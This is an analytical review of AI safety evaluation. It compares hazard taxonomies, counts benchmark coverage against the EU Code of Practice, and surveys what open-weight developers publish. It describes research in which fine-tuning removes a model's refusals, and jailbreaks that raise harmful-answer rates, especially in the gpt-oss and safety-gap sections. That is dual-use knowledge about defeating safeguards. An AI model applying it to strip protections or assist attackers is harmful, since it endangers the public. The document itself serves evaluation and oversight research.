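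Groups of experts can also write a list from scratch. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how an open working group, mainly researchers and engineers, chose the benchmark's 12 hazards by consensus. This method produces a short list with clear definitions, but what it includes depends on who takes part.

A fourth approach starts from incidents. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects reports of harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused. Such a list contains real problems, but new ones are slow to appear in it, and it leaves out harms that victims never notice or never trace to an AI system. The taxonomy from Eticas, an auditing firm, has a similar bias. The firm based it on audits of more than fifty AI systems, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues say its best-developed parts are the ones their clients most often needed.

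### Four lists compared

AILuminate's 12 hazards fall into three groups:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- Nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy
- Contextual hazards, which matter only in some products: sexual content and specialised advice

A single entry can be very broad. "Nonviolent crimes" includes fraud, labour trafficking, arson, drug production, illegal gun-making and hacking, so a model could get a good grade for this hazard despite doing poorly on one of them.

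NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) lists twelve risk areas: CBRN information, invented facts, dangerous or hateful content, data privacy, environmental impacts, harmful bias and homogenization, people's relationship with AI systems, information integrity, information security, intellectual property, obscene or abusive content, and the supply chain. NIST wrote it to help organisations manage risk, and chat prompts cannot test several of the areas, such as the supply chain.

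Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to cover as many risks as possible in *ForesightSafety Bench*. They pooled prompts from existing benchmarks, sorted them under new headings with the help of a language model, and wrote new scenarios where they found gaps. Of the benchmark's 94 risk dimensions, 30 concern familiar kinds of harmful content, 24 concern particular industries, and 40 cover AI agents, scientific research, robots, social behaviour, the environment and catastrophic risks.

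Discrimination and environmental damage each appear in some of these lists and not in others.

| List | Size | Discrimination | Environmental damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AILuminate 1.0 | 12 hazards | Planned for a later version | Absent |
| AIR 2024 | 314 categories | 60 categories | None of the 16 second-level headings |
| NIST profile | 12 areas | One area, shared with homogenization | One area |
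| ForesightSafety Bench | 94 dimensions | Parts of several, such as biased hiring | Seven dimensions |

Two lists may use the same heading for different harms. NIST's environmental area mainly covers the resources that AI systems consume, which evaluators can't measure by prompting a model. Six of ForesightSafety's seven environmental dimensions cover advice that would damage nature, such as how to dump waste or overfish. On all seven, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 0.7% of plain prompts and 32% of prompts with a jailbreak added. AILuminate would not have revealed this weakness, because it has no environmental category.

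A long list of harms can still be poorly tested. Tong and colleagues wrote 140 test cases for seven kinds of social behaviour, such as flattery and bluffing, or 20 for each. If a model passes all 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the formula in the previous section. Some tests are also only loosely related to the entries they are meant to measure. The benchmark uses GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, to test "scalable oversight", which concerns whether people can supervise AI on work that is hard to check. A model may do badly on GPQA only because it doesn't know enough science.

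A single category can also contain several different problems. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published results on whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal an email address that appeared earlier in the conversation. It never did when asked directly. After one example of a model giving out such information, it revealed the address 51% of the time, and after three examples, 84%. All three results belong under "privacy", but a benchmark that only asked directly would have recorded no leaks. The Eticas taxonomy also separates this problem from memorisation, in which a model repeats personal details from its training data.

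### Every combination needs its own prompts

Suppose a developer wanted to test all 314 AIR 2024 categories in 20 languages and three settings: single questions, long conversations and tasks with tools. The number of combinations, or cells, would be:

314 × 20 × 3 = 18,840

With 30 prompts per cell, the developer would need 565,200 prompts, 47 times as many as in AILuminate's official test set. A person grading one answer a minute would take 9,420 hours, nearly five years of full-time work. Even a perfect score in a cell would leave an upper limit of 9.5% on its failure rate, as calculated in the previous section. Getting that limit below 1% would take about 300 prompts per cell, or 5.7 million altogether.

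Of the 314 categories, 72 pair a type of privacy violation with a type of sensitive data, and another 60 pair a discriminatory act with one of 20 protected characteristics, such as age or disability. That implies three acts for each characteristic. People can also face discrimination because of two characteristics at once, and 20 characteristics make 190 possible pairs. Covering each pair with three acts would add 570 categories, more than the whole existing list.

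People have to write realistic prompts in 20 languages and check that the judge model is reliable in each of them. This is a bigger obstacle than computing power, since a program can send half a million prompts and the judge model can grade the answers. Some cells would make little sense, which reduces the total somewhat.

Testing a random sample of cells takes less work and gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate across the whole grid, but it provides little information about any one cell. For example, a model could do well on average and still give dangerous answers about self-harm in Bengali.

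### What 210 benchmarks leave out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. They classified them by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative. They found that:

- 170 test only predefined risks, with prompts or other triggers fixed in advance
- 72 state which risks they leave out
- 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates
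- 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of these give a principled reason for their scale

Of the 40 benchmarks that go beyond predefined risks, 33 look for new examples of problems researchers already expect, for instance by generating new jailbreaks automatically. Five test for problems known from other areas of machine learning, such as failure on unfamiliar data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted.

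The figure of 72 is perhaps the most worrying, because stating exclusions takes almost no effort. When a benchmark's documentation doesn't mention a harm, readers can't tell whether its makers thought the harm unimportant, found it too hard to test or never considered it.

Pass-or-fail rates also don't measure how serious each failure is, as in the sick-note example, so two models with the same 5% failure rate could pose very different risks.

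### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Benchmarks also usually ignore how common each kind of request is. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

One demonstration uses Claude 3 Haiku, a hosted model from Anthropic. The refusal rates come from tests based on AIR 2024, and the request shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots.

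Two rows of the paper's main table are inconsistent. Each result should equal the request share multiplied by one minus the refusal rate. For violence and extremism, the table gives a refusal rate of 0.806, a request share of 0.0079 and a result of 0.0115, but those inputs produce 0.0015. For sexual content, it gives 0.848, 0.0593 and 0.0012, but those inputs produce 0.0090. The printed results match the refusal rates only if the two request shares are swapped.

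The paper's appendix suggests that the request shares are correct and the other figures are in the wrong rows. In the appendix, the refusal rate of 0.806 and the result of 0.0115 are for sexual content, while 0.848 and 0.0012 are for violence and extremism. The table below shows the results for both arrangements of the figures, as expected failures per million requests.

| Category | Share of real requests | Printed result | Recomputed from the main table | Recomputed with the appendix's refusal rates |
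| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,530 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,010 | 11,500 |

Sexual content is the most frequent failure by a wide margin with either set of refusal rates, whereas violence and extremism rank first in the main table. The correction doesn't undermine the broader argument that categories with similar refusal rates can differ greatly in how often users see harmful answers. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model in the same appendix, refused 44% of self-harm requests and 42% of sexual ones. Weighted by how often users make each kind of request, those rates would produce about 280 failures per million requests on self-harm and 34,400 on sexual content.

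These estimates are rough, because they assume that a model fails on real requests as often as it fails on benchmark prompts in the same category. WildChat's users may also not be typical, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which have no central usage logs. Someone who chooses a local model for privacy may well ask it different things.

Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. Self-harm has the lowest figure in the table, but a single bad answer there could contribute to a death. To estimate risk, one also needs a measure of severity, and Yu and colleagues work through an example for copyright on a platform with about 1,000 daily users. They multiply five numbers:

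- a 0.6% failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo on copyright requests with jailbreaks
- a 1% share of queries that use a jailbreak
- a 0.2% chance that an alleged infringement leads to a lawsuit
- 3.65 million queries a year
- typical damages of about $31,600

The estimate is on the order of $10,000 a year and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. For example, the 1% figure includes jailbreaks unrelated to copyright, and the calculation leaves out people who ask for copyrighted text directly. But the assumptions are explicit, so anyone with better data can replace them. Copyright damages are naturally measured in money, but hate speech and self-harm have no comparably simple unit.

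### Counting questions against the EU's list

Another way to look for gaps is to compare existing benchmarks with a list of risks from regulators. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) does this with the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the AI Act. The code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. It also lists model capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to them.

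The researchers chose six benchmarks with a total of 194,955 questions. Large AI developers commonly used five of them, including BBQ, TruthfulQA and the general knowledge test MMLU. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, was a newer set of very difficult academic questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the 13 capabilities and nine tendencies in the code. The researchers then tried three language models on the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels agreed best with the experts' (Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies), so the researchers used it to label the full collection.

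The code doesn't specify which capabilities and tendencies belong to which risk, so the researchers decided that themselves and added up the labels.

| EU risk | Labels | As a share of all questions | Largest component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Invented facts: 104,640 |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | Harmful use of capabilities: 1,857 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness: 1,353 |
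| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Conflict with human intentions: 813 |

The percentages differ greatly but are hard to interpret. Only 17 of the 3,396 labels under CBRN weapons are for CBRN capabilities. The rest are for general traits such as lawlessness, which also makes up most of the cyber offence total. A question with two relevant labels counts twice, so the percentages are not shares of the questions.

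The 88.2% for manipulation is even less meaningful. Most of it comes from labels for invented facts, and most of those come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to an exam question can count as an invented fact. A developer could therefore raise its measured coverage of manipulation by adding geography questions. Gemini's labels for Humanity's Last Exam look doubtful too. It marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions as testing harmful use of capabilities and the same number as testing invented facts, which suggests that it labelled much of the exam as a block.

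The totals also depend on what the researchers chose to count. They count 115,700 questions for MMLU, but its test set has only about 14,000. The larger number matches the full download, which includes 99,842 training questions that developers don't use for scoring. The collection also omits WMDP, which has 1,681 questions on biology and chemistry. Adding it would raise the number of CBRN questions from 17 to about 1,700.

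Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers commonly disclosed, and acknowledge that more specialised tests exist, some of them confidential. Their results are therefore better evidence of what developers reported in 2025 than of which tests were available. Even if they had included every test, the number of questions would be a weak measure of coverage. A thousand easy multiple-choice questions may reveal less about a model's ability to help with a weapon than twenty realistic tasks graded by biologists.

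None of the 194,955 questions was labelled as concerning evasion of human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. Some labels are probably wrong, but if the benchmarks had covered these subjects seriously, some questions would almost certainly have been labelled for at least one of them.

### The case for narrow benchmarks

Nobody can test for every harm, so there is a good argument for testing a few well. A short, fixed list makes results easier to compare because every model gets the same prompts under the same rules. Adding categories to a benchmark changes its overall average even when the models stay the same, so scores from the old and new versions are no longer comparable.

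A short list also takes far fewer prompts to test in depth. AILuminate's official set has 1,000 prompts for each hazard, enough for a perfect score to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to about 0.3%. Testing all 314 AIR 2024 categories at the same depth would take 314,000 prompts for just one language and one setting.

The main benefit of a narrow scope is that it makes it easier to agree on what counts as harm. Ghosh and colleagues describe written rules that settle many disputes before anyone grades an answer. Human graders must apply the benchmark's policy rather than their personal views, and must treat truly ambiguous answers as harmless. The rules allow a character in a story to encourage a bank robbery, but don't allow the model to encourage one in its own voice. They also allow general knowledge, but not a plan that combines scattered facts into steps for committing a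 crime. Such rules help with automated grading too, because it is easier to train a judge model for one precisely defined task than for harm in general.

Clear grading rules can leave out part of the harm. AILuminate's category for specialised advice covers medical, legal, financial and electoral questions. An answer passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, and graders do not check whether the advice is correct. This makes the grading consistent, but a model could recommend the wrong treatment, add that the user should consult a doctor, and pass. Checking accuracy would require medical experts, who would cost more and sometimes disagree.

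Eticas divides its list of risks according to how its auditors test them. They split an entry if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if they would always test them together. The list currently has 70 entries, and a typical audit uses between ten and thirty, depending on the product. For example, a tool for screening job applicants needs careful tests for discrimination but few questions about nerve gas. The list is harder to narrow for a general-purpose open-weight model, because the developer doesn't know what people will build with it.

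Narrow benchmarks can also include information about frequency and severity, which most broad ones lack. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to US teenagers with mental health problems. They took the frequency of each problem from a national survey of young people and based severity on an existing clinical scale, with experts setting the numerical weights. Their judge model matched an expert's rating exactly on 77% of 30 sampled answers, so its individual scores warrant caution. Comparable data would be very hard to find for all 94 ForesightSafety dimensions, let alone 314 categories.

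A narrow benchmark is most likely to mislead when people treat its result as a verdict on overall safety. Ghosh and colleagues try to prevent this by listing the limits of AILuminate 1.0. It tests only single exchanges in English, includes no expert attackers who adapt to the model's replies, and leaves bias for a future version.

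## What developers publish when they release a model

Developers choose how much of their safety testing to publish, and four surveys have looked at what they publish. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly half a million projects on Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the model cards of the site's 500 most-downloaded models for words about safety. Casper and colleagues read the reports on ten popular language models, and Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 model families.

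| Survey | Models covered | What the survey counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 projects, June 2024 | Any documentation of risks | 2.2% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields in the model card | 75.2% |
| Casper and colleagues | Ten popular models released in 2025 | A modified-weights test | 1 of 10 |
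| Paskov and colleagues | 37 families, January 2025 to April 2026 | All four criteria for evaluating open weights | 1 of 37 |

The results range from 2.2% to 75.2% mainly because the surveys covered different models and counted different things. No survey counted how many models have a published refusal rate.

### Most uploads have no risk documentation

In June 2024 Hugging Face hosted 700,072 projects. Chakraborti and colleagues excluded those that had private files or weren't ready to use. Of the 456,545 that remained, 15.9% had some documentation of how the developer had evaluated the model, and 2.2%, or about 10,000, had some documentation of its risks. A large number of the site's uploads come from amateurs, so these figures are weak evidence of what large companies document.

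The original developer's safety results may no longer apply to a fine-tuned copy of a model, and the only documentation for people who download that copy may be what the uploader wrote.

The researchers then studied 7,902 projects that had enough information to compare and licences that met two common definitions of open source. Developers who documented an evaluation were much more likely to document risks, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as the project's age and popularity.

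Models that scored higher in evaluations, by contrast, were less likely to come with documentation of their risks. This finding covers the 789 of these projects that had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models by test accuracy. One plausible reason is that describing a model's faults takes work and doesn't raise its leaderboard score. Chakraborti and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study in which people found the risks section the longest and hardest part of a model card to fill in. But the result is only a correlation, and the data come from the leaderboard's first edition, which ended in June 2024.

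### What a word search can find

Popular models have much fuller documentation. Of the 500 that Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had a model card, 425 stated a licence, 376 had safety-specific fields and 106 referred to a use policy. They also searched for keywords based on NIST's list of risk areas, and found words about information security for 288 models, CBRN weapons for 256 and bias for 183.

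This does not mean that developers tested 256 models for weapons risks. Each of these invented sentences would count as a mention of chemical weapons:

- "You may not use this model to develop chemical weapons."
- "The model may give inaccurate answers about chemical weapons."
- "We removed documents about chemical weapons from the training data."
- "The model refused 96 of 100 requests for help with chemical weapons."

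Only the last sentence reports a test result. A word search can also miss results, for example when they are in a separate report that the card links to, or when the developer uses an unexpected term. A test of phishing emails might be listed under "illicit" activity without the word "fraud".

Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections rely on general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested the model, which failures it found or what kinds of attack made them more likely. A user can't check these disclaimers or use them to estimate how the model would behave in situations such as a long role-play.

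Most cards also don't explain where a model's safety behaviour came from. Developers often train a new model partly on another model's answers, or use another model to rate its answers. The new model can pick up the older one's behaviour, including what it refuses and how. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would name these earlier models, describe the safety training and report test results under stated conditions.

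The number of safety keywords in a model card depended much more on who made the model than on how often it was downloaded, which explained less than 1% of the variation. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand does not drive better documentation.

That conclusion holds only within the sample. All 500 models are very popular, so the comparison can't show whether popular models have fuller documentation than obscure ones. The 2.2% figure for Hugging Face as a whole suggests that they do, although it comes from older data and a different method.

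The survey also counted individual models, not model families, and Qwen models made up 96 of the 500. If Alibaba added one paragraph on safety to all its model cards, the survey's percentages could rise by up to 19 points without any new testing.

### Rules about use

On the five-level scale, a use policy counts as a mention without a result. The 106 models with a policy make up 21.2% of the sample. This excludes all 96 Qwen models, because neither their model cards nor their licences refer to Alibaba's policy for Qwen. Including them would raise the share to 40.4%.

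Use policies for open-weight models are also hard to enforce. Of the 500 models, 307 have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which grant broad rights to use, change and share the model. A separate policy forbidding some uses conflicts with those rights. Chae and colleagues add that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. Even if a policy is binding, the developer usually can't see who is breaking it.

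Some developers are moving toward restrictions on how their models are used, and others are moving away from them. According to Lambert's lecture on open-weight AI, *Open Language Models* (2026), Google attached use restrictions to the first three generations of its Gemma models but released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 license. Meta's Muse models and MiniMax's M3 have acceptable-use policies. Z.AI set a different kind of condition for GLM-5.3, requiring a security review above a $10 billion threshold. Lambert notes that the courts haven't tested many of these terms.

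A survey that counts use policies would therefore rate Gemma 4 below Gemma 3, regardless of the safety tests Google ran on either model. A use policy is better evidence of a company's legal choices than of its safety testing.

### What the reports on ten popular models contain

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model that year, and took the most popular model from each. They read the model cards and technical reports, instead of searching for keywords, to look for five safeguards that matter particularly for open-weight models: choosing training data with safety in mind, training the model to resist tampering, testing it with modified weights, releasing it in stages, and making copies traceable.

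None of the documents mentioned training against tampering, staged release or tracing. The table shows what they contained on the other two.

| Model | Developer | Safety in choosing training data | Modified-weights test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
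| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| Llada-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention |

For its separate paper on gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could make it.

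The table shows how much developers wrote about their methods, not whether the methods worked. For example, OpenAI wrote a paragraph on training data, but Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own paper as evidence that the filtering was ineffective. Some other entries describe later-stage safety training, which is easier to undo than leaving dangerous material out of pre-training. Model cards also often omit basic details, such as how much data the developer removed, which makes filters hard to compare.

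Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" doesn't imply the developer did nothing. They deliberately left out ordinary safety training and testing, which hosted models also need, so a developer with "no mention" in every column could still have published refusal rates. The survey also excluded separate filter models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, because anyone running an open-weight model can run it without them.

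These gaps may exist because developers don't use these safeguards, because they use them without writing about them, or because the methods aren't yet good enough to be worth using. The last explanation is plausible for training against tampering, which fine-tuning can still undo. It is less plausible for tests of modified weights, since OpenAI has shown that a developer can run one before release.

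Paskov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger and more recent sample of 37 model families, most of which met none of the four criteria. Casper co-wrote both surveys, so they aren't fully independent, but together they are fairly strong evidence that developers rarely publish tests designed for open weights.

### The newest models came out after the surveys

Open-weight models have changed a great deal since the most recent survey period ended in April 2026. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable in September. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) covered another DeepSeek version, V4.1 Flash 1017, in October.

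*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the most capable open-weight model as of December, and Amazon's Ergo as the most capable from the US. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after a proprietary model first reached the same score on a combined index of AI benchmarks. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, 175 days after a proprietary model first reached Ergo's score.

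Safety results for earlier models in a family don't substitute well for results on the new one. The developer may have changed the safety training, as the Apertus team did between versions 1.0 and 1.5, and a more capable model can give more useful help when it answers a harmful request. The surveys are good evidence of what developers published for the models of 2025 and early 2026, but they don't show whether the developers of the latest models have done better.

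### Reporting results by category

The gpt-oss card shows why separate scores are useful. The larger model's three scores for illicit but non-violent requests average 0.89. If OpenAI had published only that average, readers would not have known that nearly all the failures came from the longer, harder conversations.

The next table applies the five-level scale to the gpt-oss card and two reports discussed earlier, *Olmo 3* and *Apertus 1.5*. Each entry gives the highest level the document reached for that harm domain.

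| Harm domain | gpt-oss | Olmo 3 | Apertus 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Modified weights | Plain prompts, knowledge only | Plain prompts, knowledge only |
| Cyberattacks | Modified weights | Plain prompts, knowledge only | Plain prompts, knowledge only |
| Non-violent crime | Adversarial prompting | Adversarial prompting, combined with other harms | Adversarial prompting, combined with other harms |
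| Social bias | Plain prompts | Plain prompts | Plain prompts |

The entries marked "knowledge only" refer to WMDP, which contains no requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. HarmBench and StrongREJECT include such requests among many other kinds, so their overall scores don't show how a model responds to weapon or cyberattack requests in particular.

Combined scores can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's prompts concern non-violent crime, and a model gives harmful answers to half of those and to none of the others. It would still score 95% overall. A developer could avoid this problem with almost no extra work by publishing the results for each category, since it has already run the prompts and graded the answers.

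The developer should also state the number of prompts in each category, because a score from only ten or 20 is very uncertain.

### General assurances

Meta announced Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* and published the model's weights the same day. The model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and can run on two high-end desktop computers.

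The announcement's safety section has three short paragraphs. Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the results show "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also says the model met the release thresholds in the company's safety framework, which covers the most severe risks.

The announcement doesn't name the risk categories, give a score for any of them, or explain what Meta means by "strong". A model that refuses 90% of plain requests and one that refuses 99% of jailbreaks could both fit that description. In the table above, the announcement would count as "not mentioned" for all four harm domains.

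Meta put the detailed results in a separate model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Publishing a short announcement for general readers and a longer document for specialists is reasonable, but a journalist or customer who reads only the announcement learns that Meta is satisfied with the results without learning what they were. The timing of the full report also matters more than it would for a hosted model, because Meta can't recall the weights if outside readers find a serious problem in the report.

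Meta's announcement also doesn't say whether the model would still meet the release thresholds after someone had fine-tuned it to stop refusing. The announcement encourages people to customise the model and recommends software for doing so. PyTorch, the project behind that software, describes support for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its post *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

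Meta also published a long safety document, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, for the original, closed version of Muse Spark. The report covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, loss of control, content safety and the model's general behaviour. It concludes that the remaining risks were acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", the company's assistant.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to Muse Spark Open, which is the open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, a later model than the one in the report. Meta's assistant also has the protections of a hosted model, while people who download the weights can run the model without those protections.

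Z.AI gives a similar assurance, saying that it finished its safety evaluations before releasing the full weights of GLM-5.3. That is the right order, but the statement doesn't include the results.

### Results that arrive after release

Developers sometimes publish safety results long after the weights. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but published a safety evaluation months later, attached to a paper about the model in *Nature*. People deciding whether to use R1 in its first weeks did not have that evaluation.

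Safety results published after a model's release are still useful, because people may use and build on the model for years. But they complicate surveys of what developers publish, because a gap recorded one month may be filled the next. Surveys should therefore give the date each model was checked and distinguish results available at release from later ones.

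## Tests of dangerous capabilities and of modified weights

A refusal score describes an open-weight model only as its developer released it, and a retrained copy can behave very differently. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on long written questions about creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but a copy that OpenAI had retrained scored higher than the experts.

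Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that retraining could bring an open-weight model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% without reducing its general ability. Earlier developers had used refusal scores to estimate the possible harm from their open-weight models, but those scores are almost no help in estimating the harm from a model retrained this way.

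A developer who wants to know what a hostile user could do with a model needs two other measurements. A dangerous-capability test on modified weights shows how much the model can help once its safeguards are weak. A comparison with other available models shows how much of that help they don't already provide. If an existing open model scores 40% on a test and the new one scores 42%, releasing the new one probably adds little risk in that area, even if 42% is alarming in itself.

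### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an attacker could retrain gpt-oss substantially but couldn't build a model like it from scratch. OpenAI played the attacker, using its own best training methods, and worked only on the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

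OpenAI wanted to know whether the retrained model would reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The framework also covers cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI did not retrain the model for self-improvement because it thought the model was far from High in that area and would remain so after extra training.

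The biology version received extra training in biology and in searching the web. The table sets its results beside those of human experts.

| Biology test | What it asks | Expert scores | Retrained gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form questions | Written answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions on laboratory problems | 40% on average | Above |
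| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that rarely appears in print | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in 108 published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in 52 unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

The model did well on written knowledge and worse at working out why an experiment had failed. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that this weakness mattered so much because a model's rating could depend heavily on ProtocolQA, a test with 108 questions. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3, a hosted model close to the High level, had not already beaten the experts. OpenAI later added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also fell short of the experts.

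OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so it served as a reference point. On the in-house biology tests that Wallace and colleagues report, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, with web browsing.

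The in-house comparison with open models also included Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was clearly ahead of all three on TroubleshootingBench, but at least one of them came close on each of the other tests. OpenAI hadn't retrained the other models or given them web browsing in its own tests, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens the case for releasing it.

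To test cyberattack capabilities, OpenAI trained a separate version of gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles with a hidden piece of text to find. It then tested this version on professional-level puzzles and in five simulated computer networks. On the puzzles, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. No model completed an attack on any of the networks unaided.

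Retraining helped much less on the cyber tasks than in biology. The original model had never refused them, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures also had little to do with hacking. It misjudged time limits, used tools badly and gave up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention doing so on a live system.

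OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either area, and the company released the weights on 5 August 2025. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small, but they warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each new open model is slightly more dangerous than the last, open models can become very dangerous without any single release looking like a large step.

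### What outside reviewers could and couldn't check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. OpenAI didn't ask them to repeat the retraining, because it considered that too resource-intensive.

METR describes its role as intentionally narrow. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between a draft of the paper and the final version, though it says its conclusions stayed the same.

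The review led OpenAI to correct a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, add training data on faulty laboratory procedures, and separate refusals from other failures. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of METR's six most urgent recommendations.

The sixth was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. This is probably the most serious weakness in the published evaluation. Readers who compare the model's scores with the experts' still can't tell which scores would have changed OpenAI's conclusion.

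The evaluation also has gaps in what it covers:

- All five tests in the model card's section on biological and chemical capability concern biology, so the results say little about chemical weapons.
- Most of the biology questions are harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in making a weapon. They don't measure what a novice could achieve in a laboratory with the model's help.
- OpenAI didn't try putting back the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the pre-training data, which might have raised the scores further.
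- The threat model leaves out better-resourced organisations. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights.

### How the safety gap grows with model size

OpenAI tested one model in great depth. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, tested ten models with fewer resources and studied the effect of model size. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) covers five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The researchers also published their testing software.

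They multiply a model's hazardous knowledge by its willingness to share it:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests answered

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with safeguards

The researchers measured accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They also generated 1,111 dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and used an automated grader to decide whether each model had answered or refused.

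In the Llama family, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but the modified models answered up to 95% of the dangerous biology requests, while the originals typically answered fewer than 5%.

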